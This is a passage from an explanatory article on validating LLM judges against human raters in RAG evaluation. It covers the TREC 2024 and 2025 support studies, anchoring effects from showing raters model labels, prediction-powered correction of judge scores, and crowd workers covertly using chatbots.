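Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published percentages, is about 0.33 when raters worked from scratch and 0.57 when they post-edited. GPT-4o was the more lenient judge in both conditions.

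Thakur and colleagues found mistakes by both GPT-4o and the human raters. GPT-4o sometimes treated related terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", as equivalent. It could also overlook a claim at the end of a sentence and mark the whole sentence as fully supported, or mark a sentence as partially supported when the passage shared only its theme.

The raters' mistakes came mostly from careless reading. They missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage and marked the sentence they were checking as unsupported. In two examples, GPT-4o was right and the rater was wrong. One sentence said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the rater chose no support although the passage gave both ages. The other said that Swift started dating Harry Styles soon after a breakup, and the rater chose full support although the published extract from the passage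 doesn't mention Styles.

### Help or anchoring?

The rise from 56% to 72% could mean that GPT-4o's labels helped. A rater who was about to mark the Joe Jonas sentence as unsupported might see "full support", reread the passage and find the ages. The rise could also come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion one sees. The two conditions also used different questions, and the post-edited ones may have been easier. GPT-4o chose partial support, the label involved in most disagreements, for 36% of the pairs in the first set and 32% in the second.

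In the table, cases in which GPT-4o chose full support and the rater chose none rose slightly with post-editing, from 5.9% to 6.3%. They should have fallen if post-editing had mainly helped raters find statements they had overlooked. Two-level disagreements didn't become rarer either, so the raters weren't simply approving everything. Agreement rose because one-level disagreements, where a rater has the least reason to insist, became much rarer. This looks more like anchoring on borderline cases than better reading, but the questions differed, so it's impossible to be sure. A proper test would have raters judge the same pairs with and without the model's label, and compare both sets of judgements with carefully checked answers.

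The closer agreement on labels didn't produce closer rankings of systems. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same study, reports a Kendall's tau between human and GPT-4o rankings of 0.88 to 0.89 when raters labelled from scratch, and 0.79 to 0.82 when they post-edited. The post-edited rankings were probably noisier because they were based on only 14 questions.

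Two randomised experiments show how strong anchoring can be. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowd workers label the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, majorities chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When raters could see GPT-4's labels, majorities chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them.

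The suggestions saved no time, but they greatly raised GPT-4's measured performance. Its F1 score, which falls both when a model assigns wrong labels and when it misses right ones, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Agreement between raters also rose, so it did not reveal the problem. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five raters chose was 8% without help and 38% when those labels were already selected on the screen. The raters failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, so the suggestions did not obviously make them less attentive.

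*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found over-reliance on AI in a task with right answers. Anchoring may still be weaker when a passage on the screen can settle the matter than in a subjective task such as choosing themes. In the study, 2,784 people reviewed what they were told were an AI system's readings of carbon dioxide figures in company reports. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one accepted more wrong figures than those who did not. People with favourable attitudes to AI also missed more errors than sceptics did, and bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect.

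A form would probably have the same problem if raters could keep GPT-4o's label with one click but had to explain any change. Requiring a quotation or a reason in either case would be better. Raters could also choose a label before seeing the model's, which would give the team an independent label to analyse. Jain and colleagues cite research in which committing to a decision first reduced over-reliance on AI advice.

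### The argument from the disputed cases

To find out who was right when NIST's raters and GPT-4o disagreed, Thakur and colleagues sampled 537 disagreements, about 15 per question. An independent person then judged each pair from scratch. Spelled out, the argument they draw from this goes as follows:

1. On disputed pairs from the from-scratch condition, the independent rater chose GPT-4o's label 51% of the time and the NIST rater's 31% of the time. With post-editing, the figures were 52% and 37%.
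2. When two judges disagree, the one a careful third judge sides with more often is probably the more accurate.
3. When NIST's raters and GPT-4o agree, replacing one with the other changes nothing.
4. GPT-4o is therefore at least as accurate as NIST's raters.
5. LLM judges can therefore be a reliable alternative to human raters for judging support.

The researchers sampled only pairs on which the two judges disagreed. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the judges, because they gave identical labels to all the other pairs. But it does matter for the last step, because both judges could have been wrong on the pairs where they agreed, and nobody checked those. It also makes the difference look larger than it is, since disagreements made up 44% of the from-scratch pairs, and a 20-point lead on those is only about nine points overall.

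The percentages are also easy to misread. GPT-4o had chosen "partial support" for about 55% of the disputed from-scratch pairs and NIST's raters for about 29%, so someone who gave that answer every time would have agreed more often with GPT-4o. Kappa is more informative here because it would be zero for that person. The independent rater's kappa was 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with NIST's raters, so the preference for GPT-4o's labels was real, though modest.

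Relying on one independent rater is a more serious weakness. This person chose full support for half of the disputed pairs, while NIST's raters had chosen no support for 47% of them. GPT-4o was also more lenient than NIST's raters, so the independent rater may have agreed with it partly because both were lenient, and a stricter rater might have agreed with NIST's raters instead. Several independent raters, judging alone and then discussing their disagreements, would have given a much firmer answer.

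Thakur and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 405B judge the disputed pairs. It agreed with GPT-4o much more closely than the independent person did, with a kappa of 0.60 on the from-scratch pairs. This agreement is only weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, because the two models may share errors. Both chose partial support for about half of the disputed pairs, and if models tend to choose it whenever the topic matches, they will agree even when both are wrong.

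The follow-up is good evidence that a single NIST label isn't a gold standard. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4o's labels are.

### The comparison a year later

In TREC 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues compared NIST's raters with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 17 questions. They report that the raters and the model ranked the systems similarly overall but differed more on individual questions, and they consider the model a reliable substitute for the raters when ranking whole systems.

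The model was again more lenient than the raters, giving every system a higher weighted recall, by about 13 points on average. The increase was uneven, which changed the ranking. Some systems gained only 4 points, while one gained 31 and moved from 17th in the raters' ranking to sixth in the model's. The raters also scored one system slightly above another, at 0.78 to 0.76, while the model scored the second well above the first, at 0.92 to 0.82. Even if the model's scores correlate highly with the raters' across dozens of systems, it can therefore misrank the two that a team is choosing between.

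### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

ARES, the tool from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, corrects its judge's scores with a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form:

- corrected score = judge's score on the large set + (raters' score on the sample − judge's score on the sample)

Suppose the kettle shop's LLM judge checks 2,000 answers and passes 83% of them as faithful. Raters and the judge then separately label another 200 answers, chosen at random from the same source:

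| | Raters: faithful | Raters: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: faithful | 160 | 10 |
| Judge: unfaithful | 2 | 28 |

The judge passed 170 of the 200 (85%) and the raters passed 162 (81%), so the judge's pass rate was four points too high. Subtracting four points from 83% gives a corrected score of 79%.

The judge passed 85% of the sample and 83% of the large set, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier. The correction accounts for this, which the shop could not have done by reporting the raters' 81% alone. The correction also makes the estimate more precise, with a standard error of about 1.9 points, compared with 2.8 for the raters' labels alone. Without the judge, the shop would need about 420 human ratings to get the same precision.

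Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from answers on which the judge and the raters differ. If they had differed on 26 of the 200 answers (the judge wrongly passing 22 and wrongly failing four) instead of 12, the standard error would have been about 2.6 points, hardly lower than with the raters alone. A poor judge therefore saves little human work, although it doesn't bias the corrected score.

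The method treats the raters' labels as the truth, so it can't remove their mistakes. The raters must work without seeing the judge's verdicts. If anchoring led them to accept five of the judge's ten false passes, the correction would shrink from 4 points to 1.5, and the shop would report 81.5% instead of 79%. A team comparing two systems should measure the correction separately for each, since the judge may overrate one much more than the other, as GPT-OSS 120B did. The correction applies only to averages, so it can't show which of the 2,000 answers the judge got wrong.

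A correlation between automatic and human scores is a less useful check. Brabant points out that a score measuring only how easy each question is would correlate with human ratings, because easy questions tend to get good answers, but it would give every system the same result. In Brabant's test, a score meant to measure retrieval correlated at nearly 0.7 with ratings of the final answers, which Brabant considers too high to come from retrieval quality alone. Brabant recommends testing scores on at least two systems to see whether they distinguish between answers to the same question.

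### Raters who secretly use a model

Checking a language model's judgements against human labels makes sense only if people produced the labels themselves. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text. In a later experiment, they estimated that around 30% used one when the instructions didn't mention models. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

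These workers were writing text, and a rater who only has to click "full support" may have less reason to use a chatbot. But covert use is harder to detect in ratings, because a click leaves no text to analyse. The estimates therefore can't be applied directly to rating tasks, though they show that a team can't assume its raters work without a chatbot.

If the raters' chatbot runs on the same model as the LLM judge, the validation is circular. The judge will seem to agree closely with people, and the correction will be near zero. Planted items that exploit known model mistakes can help detect this. Scholer (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, found that models tend to call a passage relevant merely because it contains words from the query. A rater who keeps accepting such passages may be using a model or just skimming, so the pattern is a reason to talk to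 the rater, not proof of cheating.

### Should models replace raters?

The first argument for replacing human raters with models is cost, since people can label only a small part of most collections. *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, a 2026 paper on relevance judgements, cites studies in which models with detailed instructions were at least as accurate as people and ranked systems similarly. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites a study in which models generally did better than crowd workers. In practice, the alternative to a model is often one tired person reading quickly, so the mistakes made by NIST's trained raters strengthen the case for models.

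Opponents argue that models err in a consistent direction, so collecting more labels won't cancel the errors out. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a test collection in Brazilian Portuguese, every model gave fewer "irrelevant" labels than any of the human raters. Mackenzie (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found the same leniency across several models, whether they scored passages singly or compared them in pairs. Scholer found that some models agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other, but were still fooled by query words. A model can therefore have good overall agreement with people and still have a weakness that developers could exploit, even unintentionally.

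Accurate rankings matter most for the best systems. According to the review in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), rankings based on model judgements generally correlate with human ones but match them poorly for those systems. A model judge may also favour a RAG system that uses a similar language model to order its passages. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* cites evidence that LLM judges favour search systems built on language models, but cites none of a general bias concerning AI-written text.

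A compromise is to let the model decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people, which is the eventual aim of *LLMs as Assessors*. Jain and colleagues tested this on their 1,918 sentences. The model alone was right on 87.7%, and a majority vote of unassisted raters was right on 80.6%. Sending raters only the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, because people did better than the model on those. When raters had quotations to help them, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of the last gain may have come from practice, since the assisted raters worked later and some had taken part in earlier rounds.

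This division of labour depends on the model being unsure when it is wrong. The model that Jain and colleagues used was fairly good at this, but Mackenzie found that judges often gave inflated relevance scores with high confidence. Scholer's results suggest dividing the work by label instead, because a model's "not relevant" labels were more trustworthy than its "relevant" labels. The from-scratch labels in the TREC 2024 support study show a similar but milder pattern. When GPT-4o chose "no support", the NIST rater agreed 76% of the time, compared with 66% when it chose "full support".

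For the kettle shop, trusting a model's approval is also riskier than trusting its rejection, because a wrongly approved answer can promise a customer a repair that the warranty doesn't cover. People should therefore check the model's approvals of claims about money or warranty cover, along with a random sample of its other confident verdicts.
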